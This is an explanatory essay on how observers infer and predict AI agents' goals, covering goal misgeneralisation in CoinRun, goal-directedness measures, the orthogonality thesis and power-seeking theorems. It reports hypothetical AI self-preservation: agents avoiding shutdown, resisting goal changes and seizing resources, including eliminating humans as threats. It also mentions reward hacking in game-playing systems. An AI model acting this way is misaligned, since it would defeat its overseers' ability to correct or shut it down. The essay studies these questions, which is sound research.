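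Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, does not single out the rational courier as the right description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns any planner and reward that fit the agent into its policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Another short instruction turns the policy into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or into the trivial reward function that rewards whatever the policy does. These empty descriptions are therefore about as simple as the simplest description that fits. The anti-rational description is about as simple as the rational one because it only adds two minus signs.

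For a simple courier, the sensible description may be about as short as the empty ones, in which case simplicity favours neither. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for a human being the sensible description is longer, so Occam's razor favours the empty ones. The sensible description would have to specify exactly which of the person's choices were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include such details and take a position on what is rational, a question on which people disagree and sometimes change their minds.

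Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture and argue for it mostly informally. The whole argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the program for the correct description was just "0". The problem of the minus signs does not depend on the conjecture, so even if the conjecture is false, an observer cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

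People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent is noisily rational, meaning it makes random mistakes but chooses better options more often than worse ones. If someone makes the same mistake every day, a researcher using such a method may conclude that they want the result. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of behaviour in this field are wrong in most applications.

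### When the descriptions come apart

Any of these descriptions is enough to predict what the courier does on its usual routes, because they all give the same prediction there. Their predictions differ when something changes, for example if a new tunnel opens that is more reliable than either the road or the drone, or if the routes stay the same but someone gives the courier a fully rational planner without changing its reward function.

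| Description of the courier | A more reliable tunnel opens | The planner becomes fully rational |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants the parcel to arrive | Uses the tunnel | Carries on as before |
| Anti-rational, wants the parcel not to arrive | Uses the tunnel | Tries to stop the parcel arriving |
| Indifferent, follows a fixed rule | No prediction | No prediction |
| Rewarded for exactly what it already does | No prediction | Carries on as before |

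The tunnel distinguishes descriptions that contain information about delivery from those that only restate the courier's past behaviour. Neither it nor any other change to the roads would distinguish the rational courier from the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching an agent in more environments may not solve this problem. An observer with the wrong description could therefore predict an agent correctly for years and then be completely wrong once it became more capable.

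Few people would take the anti-rational courier seriously, but milder versions of the problem are common. A courier that is often late may want to be punctual but plan its routes badly, or it may plan well but not care about the time. Better navigation software would make the courier punctual in the first case but not in the second. Someone who had seen only the late deliveries could not predict whether the software would help.

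### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

Observers who infer an AI system's goal from the reward function used to train it can get the goal wrong, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural network agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently.

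Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour and earned the same reward, so an observer could not have told from the behaviour or the rewards which goal the agent had learned. In the test levels, an observer who relied on the reward function would have predicted that the agent would go to the coin.

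The goal "go to the wall" also fitted the agent's behaviour, so the researchers built levels in which it could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports "go right". But the agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two components had apparently learned different goals, so the agent may not have had a single goal to infer.

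In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The target in training had always been a yellow line, so the agent's behaviour there could not have shown whether colour or shape would matter more.

More varied training makes this less likely. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, found that the coin had little effect on an agent with the standard training. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of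 test levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. Even this small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than looking for the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each level, and "go right" gives a worse result than "reach the coin" in only 1 per cent of the training levels. An agent that always goes right then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average. Developers who stop training once an agent is that close may stop with this one. It will do badly if going right gives a worse result in most of the levels it meets after training. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and it does not determine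 which goal a particular agent learns.

To reduce goal misgeneralisation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary moves the coin away from the wall until the agent learns to follow it. They prove that nearly ideal adversarial training produces an agent that scores close to the best possible average on any mixture of the same levels. Existing methods are not ideal, and in maze experiments they reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The proof also requires that developers can train the agent on levels where the goals lead to different behaviour, and that the reward function is correct on those levels.

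### Measuring how well a goal predicts

The CoinRun tests suggest a reply to the worry that any behaviour fits some goal. Saying that the agent wanted to go right was informative because it correctly predicted what the agent would do in new levels, while saying that it wanted to reach the coin did not. In general, attributing a goal to an agent is informative if the goal predicts the agent's behaviour better than rival descriptions do.

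Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely an agent's path through a small grid of squares would be if it were trying to reach some particular square, and how likely the path would be if the agent were a "device" following a rule with no goal. By this test, an agent that reliably went to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck when it started from a new position, the probability was only about 0.07.

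*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a more general measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer wants to know how well the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese predicts its moves.

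Wanting the cheese does not determine how good the mouse is at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider imaginary mice at every level of success. At each level they use the most random behaviour that would achieve that success, so that they assume as little as possible about the mouse apart from its goal and its skill. They then choose the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here it is one that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the real mouse's moves:

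0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing at random gives each move a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference between the two scores, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always goes left has a goal-directedness of 0, because the hypothesis that it wants the cheese predicts its moves no better than random guessing.

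To avoid the trivial utility function, the observer defines the mouse's goal only by results, such as whether it gets the cheese, and not by its moves. If goals could refer to moves, every policy without randomness would get the highest score for some goal. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

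The researchers also tested the measure on agents that had to reach a target region in a 4-by-10 grid while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew from one square to four, agents that behaved optimally scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more of the possible policies would have done well at that goal anyway. The agents still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest target squares, which predicted where they went better than the researchers' reward function did.

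The measure still does not settle Armstrong and Mindermann's question. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it, because a mouse that wants the cheese but always does the worst thing for getting it is perfectly predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could instead be defined as negative whenever an agent does worse than chance. The mouse's behaviour would then count against its wanting the cheese, but only by assuming that mice do not systematically act against their own goals.

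The score also depends on the situations in which the observer watches the agent. In the CoinRun training levels, the agent reached the coin exactly when it reached the right-hand end, so both goals would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observers might separate true goals from spurious ones by changing the agent's situation and seeing which goal still predicts its behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

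Later research on language models has looked for evidence beyond success at a task. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because it does not fully use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates each model's abilities from its results on subtasks, then measures how fully it uses them on the whole task. For example, a model that can take measurements may not take enough of them to get an accurate estimate. This method gives an observer some separate information about the planner, but it could mislead if the model does not fully use its abilities on the subtasks either.

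In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent find its way to a goal in a two-dimensional grid. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and also examined its internal representations. The model encoded a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. The researchers conclude that behavioural tests are not enough to establish how agents represent and pursue their goals. They knew what to look for because they had set the goal themselves. Finding such a map is harder when nobody knows what goal an agent has learned. But a similar map inside the CoinRun agent might have shown whether it was keeping track of the coin before anyone moved it.

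## The orthogonality thesis and Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. An agent clever enough to outwit every human could, for example, want to count grains of sand. If he is right, an observer who cannot tell from an agent's behaviour what it wants cannot work it out from how intelligent the agent is either. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles, or orthogonal, to each other. Almost every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist.

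### What the thesis claims

Some points on the graph are empty. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or enough processing power for the goal to guide its decisions. Agents that can modify themselves may also move from one point to another. In Bostrom's example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

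The thesis also depends on Bostrom's sense of "intelligence", which covers instrumental reasoning but not the choice of ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom does not take a side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He might be very good at getting dental appointments on Tuesdays, and an observer who knew about his indifference could predict that he would choose that day.

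An agent can be possible but hard to build, so the thesis does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent the goal of their choice. Bostrom thinks an agent that only wants to count sand would be easier to build than one with anything like human values.

### Arguments for the thesis

Bostrom argues mainly that planning can serve any goal. A navigation program that finds the fastest route to a hospital can use the same method to find the fastest route to a casino, and improving the method would not make the program more likely to route to hospitals.

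One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a more intelligent agent also learns more, and something it learns might change what it wants. If Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, learning new facts does not by itself give an agent a new final goal. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so unlike a human that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, and yet be built to pursue a goal.

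In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to consult. He claims that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other goal can exist. He does not claim that an agent's goal and intelligence can vary freely over time.

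Armstrong begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine an agent with similarly unlimited resources that wants some goal G and tries to design a realistic agent to pursue it. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent agent could have goal G must say that even this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail even with a million years and huge resources. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

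Armstrong also argues that if people could build intelligent agents at all, they could build ones with a very wide range of goals. Human goals already vary widely, as saints, serial killers and conceptual artists show. People will pursue an even wider range of instrumental goals for money or under threat, and an employee who writes press releases she disagrees with is no less intelligent for doing so. Armstrong suggests that designers could combine the roles of employer and employee in a single system, which would then pursue anything the employer part could measure.

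To argue that the thesis holds for superintelligent agents, Armstrong imagines an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent agent with goal G could ask it which action would best achieve G, and then take that action. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with goal G. The argument works only if the oracle answers accurately whatever G is. Someone who thinks every superintelligence would be moral could reply that the oracle would refuse to help with an evil plan. Armstrong accepts that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build, but thinks they make it more likely.

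### Capability, goals and actions

If the thesis is true, nobody can deduce an agent's goals from its capability, so Armstrong concludes that we have to find them out directly. Capability may still be evidence about goals, because the thesis is about which agents could exist, not which are common. A programmer could write a superb chess program that tries to lose, but people generally write chess programs to win, so anyone who meets a strong one can safely assume that its goal is to win. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who warn about the danger of AI exploit this difference by defending the claim that intelligent agents with bad goals are possible and then relying on a stronger claim.

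The orthogonality thesis does not count against predicting an agent's actions from its known goals, which is a different inference from working out its goals from its intelligence. Bostrom writes that "it does not follow from the orthogonality thesis that it is impossible" to predict what particular agents will do. An agent with strange goals can still be predictable. If an agent wants only to count the sand on Boracay, we can predict how it will spend a day on the beach there more confidently than we can for a tourist. The thesis does make it more important to know the goal, since two equally intelligent agents with different goals may do opposite things.

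### Three routes to prediction

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will be motivated to do. He calls one of them predictability through design competence. If designers can give an agent a goal that it will pursue stably, an observer who knows what the designers want can predict, before the agent exists, that it will pursue that goal.

This route assumes the designers can specify what they want and that the agent will acquire that goal. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes game-playing systems that found ways to collect rewards without playing as their designers intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. An observer could have predicted this from the reward function but not from the designers' intentions. The CoinRun agents had the right reward function but learned the wrong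 goal. An observer who assumed the designers had succeeded would have been wrong in both cases.

Bostrom's second route is predictability through inheritance. If engineers scanned a person's brain in great detail and ran a digital copy of it, the copy might have the same motives as the person, and might keep some of them even after the engineers made it superintelligent. Bostrom advises caution, because the copying or later changes to the copy could corrupt the person's goals. The observer also has to know the person. Given the range of human motives that Armstrong describes, knowing only that an agent is a copy of *some* human would not narrow its goals down much.

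The remaining route is to predict from convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to seek things, such as resources, that help with almost any goal. A predictor can use this route without knowing the final goal in detail, but must assume that the agent is intelligent enough to recognise these reasons and is in a situation where they apply.

### Does a known goal stay fixed?

Knowing an agent's goal today helps predict what it will do next year only if it still has that goal then. Bostrom argues that it usually will, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps pursuing them, and so has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity, and it applies only to final goals.

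*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) illustrates the argument with a superintelligent AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something makes it wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its current goal will almost always lead to more, so it keeps that goal.

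Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might nevertheless choose to change its final goals:

- **Social signalling.** If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to make deals with it unless it values keeping its word for its own sake. The agent may then gain by adopting that as a final goal.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may want to please or frustrate them.
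- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- **Storage costs.** A courier whose utility function includes detailed scores for deliveries to Antarctica may delete them to save memory if it never expects to go there.

Häggström gives an extreme example of how other agents' preferences can lead an agent to change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser gives up its goal of making paperclips because agreeing leads to more of them.

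In all these cases the agent's current goals give it a reason to change them, so an observer who knew those goals and the circumstances might foresee the change. An observer who knew the goal but did not know about the captor would keep predicting paperclips. To foresee the change, an observer would also need to know the agent's decision rule. Häggström notes that both causal and evidential decision theorists would accept the captor's terms, but that an agent following functional decision theory apparently would not. Supporters of this newer and more controversial rule developed it partly to protect agents from such blackmail. Bostrom suggests that an evidential decision theorist might also adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere had done the same.

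People often let their goals change without any of this calculation. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even if they do not much like children now. Bostrom suggests that people may often let their goals drift because they do not know exactly what those goals are. A digital copy of a person might inherit this tendency, in which case the person's present goals would be a poor guide to what the copy wanted many years later.

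### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument is about means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has.

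A critic in an online discussion of the paper restates one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints all day without pressing the button, and the next day she leaves the wall unfinished. Southan and colleagues would say that she was never irrational, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second. The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she could see that she would not get one.

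The paper answers that depriving yourself of the means to your goal is normally irrational, but not when the means you give up is the goal itself. Once Marian has lost the goal, the unfinished wall is no longer a failure by any standard she accepts. The disagreement is about which goal she should use to judge her future.

Suppose the courier expects to deliver a parcel on 90 of the next 100 days. Tonight it can replace its goal with staying in the depot, which it would achieve every day. The table shows how many successful days it expects, depending on which goal it uses to count them.

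| Goal that the courier uses to judge each day | Keeps its goal | Switches to staying in the depot |
|---|---|---|
| The goal it has tonight | 90 | 0 |
| The goal it will have on that day | 90 | 100 |

A courier that evaluates the future by tonight's goal will keep that goal, and one that evaluates each day by the goal it has that day will switch. A courier that does not think about the future has no reason to prefer keeping its goal or switching. One participant in the discussion cites a paper in which Tom Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents resist changes to their goals if they evaluate the future by their current goals.

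Southan replied that his argument does not depend on the agent being short-sighted and does not predict what any agent will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. This is a large concession for prediction, because an observer only needs to know that the agent will probably keep its goal, not that abandoning it would be irrational. But if Southan and colleagues are right, the observer cannot infer even that from the agent's rationality alone, and also has to know something about how the agent judges its own future.

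### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that a superintelligent agent would stick to its original goal. They criticize a common argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal without questioning the goal.

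A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it needs electricity to keep playing. Müller and Cannon point out that people can also look beyond a game. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Supporters of the risk argument assume that it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it could, knowing its original goal might not help an observer much in predicting what it would eventually do.

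Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could, and sometimes might, reflect on its final goals. But he argues that it would judge any alternative by the goals it already had, and so would rarely change them outside special cases like the captor's ultimatum. He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is too intelligent to believe it. It could likewise consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, but would conclude that it does not if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go.

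The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals. An observer also could not tell the two AIs apart by their behaviour until the worthier goal turned up.

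Dung argues that Müller and Cannon's objection confuses moral reasoning with moral motivation. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent agent might be better than any human at writing ethics papers and still not care about doing what the papers recommend. Müller and Cannon had considered this kind of reply, and they doubt whether an agent can have moral insight without any moral motivation.

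People seem to revise their final goals after thinking about them, which is the best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view. Dung offers two responses. The first is that humans' final goals are really basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This preserves the comparison between humans and AI systems, but we can predict very little of what someone does all day from knowing that they want food and oxygen. The second is that humans and AI systems may differ, because training may fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning.

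### Moral facts

A moral realist, who believes that there are objective moral truths, may reject Häggström's definition of "negative utility". If killing everyone is objectively wrong, a superintelligent agent might discover this and stop wanting to do it. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, had already included moral realism among four possible objections to the theory he defends, and judged them far from conclusive. In his 2021 paper, he points out that this argument requires more than moral realism: any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

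Internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. He adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer philosophers may hold both views than these figures suggest.

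Dung thinks that even if internalism were true, it would not make a superintelligence moral. He points out that internalists usually accept that there are amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists say that an amoralist who calls something wrong is not making a genuine moral judgement. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. So internalism would change how we describe the superintelligence's statement without changing how the superintelligence acts. Bostrom likewise argues that an agent could be excellent at instrumental reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral facts.

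If the Tall Order were true, someone could infer an agent's goal from its capability, but only if they knew what morality required. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that if morality required maximizing pleasure, a moral superintelligence might convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever form produced the most pleasure. An observer who expected it to share ordinary human morality would be badly wrong about what it would do.

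There may be a middle position, which Häggström credits to Armstrong. He treats the changes in an agent's goal over time as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, it always ends at the same place. But the path might have a limited number of possible endpoints, with the starting point determining which one the agent reaches. Even an observer who knew the agent's initial goal exactly would then have to predict where it would settle.

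### Whether learning limits goals

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a weaker link between intelligence and morality. He argues that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated, since it does not make an immoral superintelligence impossible. It would still make one less likely if the sensitivity affected the AI's goals as well as its understanding.

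Dung finds some evidence for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to be very good at maximising more or less any reward function, including a trivial one such as the score in a video game. He suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal. The CoinRun agents are a counterexample to that suggestion, but they still support orthogonality because they competently pursued a goal that nobody had chosen.

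All these systems have narrow abilities compared with a superintelligence. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward function could also produce an agent that solves a wide range of complex problems in the real world. If only some reward functions could do this, such an agent's abilities would be some evidence of its goals.

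## Predicting kinds of action when the goal is unknown

An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants may still predict some of what it will do. Suppose a courier leaves the depot with a nearly empty tank. Someone who doesn't know the destination can predict that the courier will stop for fuel, because almost any trip would require it. This predicts the kind of action but not which filling station the courier will use. The prediction can also be wrong, because the courier may only be going next door.

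Bostrom uses convergent instrumental reasons to predict the behavior of intelligent agents in general. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that reaching certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thinks these predictions become more useful as agents become more intelligent.

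### Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote two early papers on the subject in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both Omohundro and Bostrom expect an agent to try to survive, preserve its desires, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom also expects it to develop better technology. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and may sometimes resist, whereas he means only that the agent has a reason to do these things.

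An agent has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends into the future. A courier that wants parcels to arrive every day next year can help deliver them if it still exists then, so it has a reason to stay in working order even if it places no value on its own existence. But Bostrom adds that a software agent may have little reason to protect any particular copy of itself, because it may be able to copy itself or move to another machine.

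An agent can usually do more for its goal with more money, energy or computing power, because these are useful for so many purposes. Gallow quotes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and because the digits never end, it would never have enough computers. Bostrom concludes that the agent would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats. He adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

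These arguments are about "almost any" final goal, but there are infinitely many possible goals, and it isn't obvious how to count them.

### One end state against three

Suppose a software courier must decide tonight whether to switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it will choose tomorrow to settle permanently at the depot, the harbour or the airport. It cares only about which of these four end states it reaches, and we don't know how it values them. To represent our ignorance, we draw a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The courier will stay on unless being off has the highest reward, so it stays on with probability 3/4.

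Staying on is usually better for the courier because it leads to more end states, so the courier's favourite is more likely to be one of those three. This calculation doesn't assume that the courier wants to survive.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove similar results for a much wider class of environments, without assuming independent draws. They start with any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. For example, if the courier gives 10 to being off and 0 to everything else, it will switch itself off. If we move the 10 to any of the other three end states, it will stay on. Turner and colleagues say that one action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

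They prove, roughly, that this holds when the futures available after the first action include a copy of the futures available after the second, with the states relabelled. The courier's only future after switching off is to be off for ever. Staying on gives it a copy of that future, because sitting at the depot for ever has the same structure, and also gives it two more futures.

Another result is that an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future tends not to end up in any particular state when there are several in which it could remain. If it cannot leave the shutdown state, it tends to avoid that state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player will soon die by going left but can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play by going another way. Going left is therefore a mistake under most reward functions, including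 many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

"Power" in the title means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, Turner and colleagues measure it as the best reward an agent could get from a state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can reach and stay in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

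The action that gives an agent more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one example, the first of two actions leads to a state with power 0.75 and the second to a state with power 0.67, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 because the state with more power is a detour for most reward functions.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems are about optimal policies. An agent that has to learn its environment may be far from optimal, and may then prefer a state with fewer options. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that can go left, where it can easily reach two end states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that has only tried actions at random has more power on the left, because it will almost certainly have found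 just one end state on the right. Similarly, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

The theorems also assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. To apply them, an observer must know what each action can lead to. In the courier example, we didn't know the goal, but we knew that there were exactly four end states and how the courier could reach them.

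The remaining assumption is a symmetry over goals, meaning that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

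### Thorstad's Dreamland

These results depend on counting end states, so they change if someone divides those states differently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move about freely but never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

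In the courier example, we could replace the off state with four permanent dreams, about sheep, goats, cows and camels. There are then seven end states. If we draw their rewards as before, there is a 4/7 probability that the courier's favourite is a dream, so it is now more likely than not to take itself out of action.

Thorstad thinks that anyone who relies on the theorem faces a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers can solve the problem of shutdown avoidance by building a Dreamland. Agents might not go, because an intelligent agent would see that the dreams are much the same and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The second answer is more plausible, but it also applies to the other end states. A courier that sees no important difference between the depot, the harbour and the airport has in effect two options,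 and the probability that it stays on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks what we should expect of a superintelligent agent, called Sia, if her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that we have no reason to expect her to value one possible world more than another, that she is as likely to value a world a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and that learning how much she values one world doesn't help us predict how much she values the others.

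If Sia has only two options in a one-off decision, these assumptions make her equally likely to prefer either. The courier's probability of preferring to stay on is 3/4 only because it can then choose its own destination. Suppose instead that a dispatcher would send it to the depot, the harbour or the airport at random. The courier would then have to compare the reward for being off with the average reward for the three destinations, and it would be equally likely to prefer either.

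Gallow finds three biases. When there are three or more options, one bias is towards those that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many different worlds, Sia's high and low values for those worlds partly cancel out, so its expected utility is usually middling. An option with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad, and so more likely to be the best. The effect may be small. In an example from Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, the probabilities of Sia choosing each of three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow also proves that, if different options never lead to exactly the same world, Sia chooses each of three options with probability at least 25 per cent, and each of four with probability at least 12.5 per cent.

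Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two results, and changing her desires would make her choose the second. If she already prefers the second, the change makes no difference, and if she prefers the first, she has a reason to resist it. So in simple cases like this, keeping her desires is sometimes better and never worse. Gallow finds that she is still more likely to keep them in this example even if she might also care about the change itself. As in Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity, Sia judges the future by the desires she has now.

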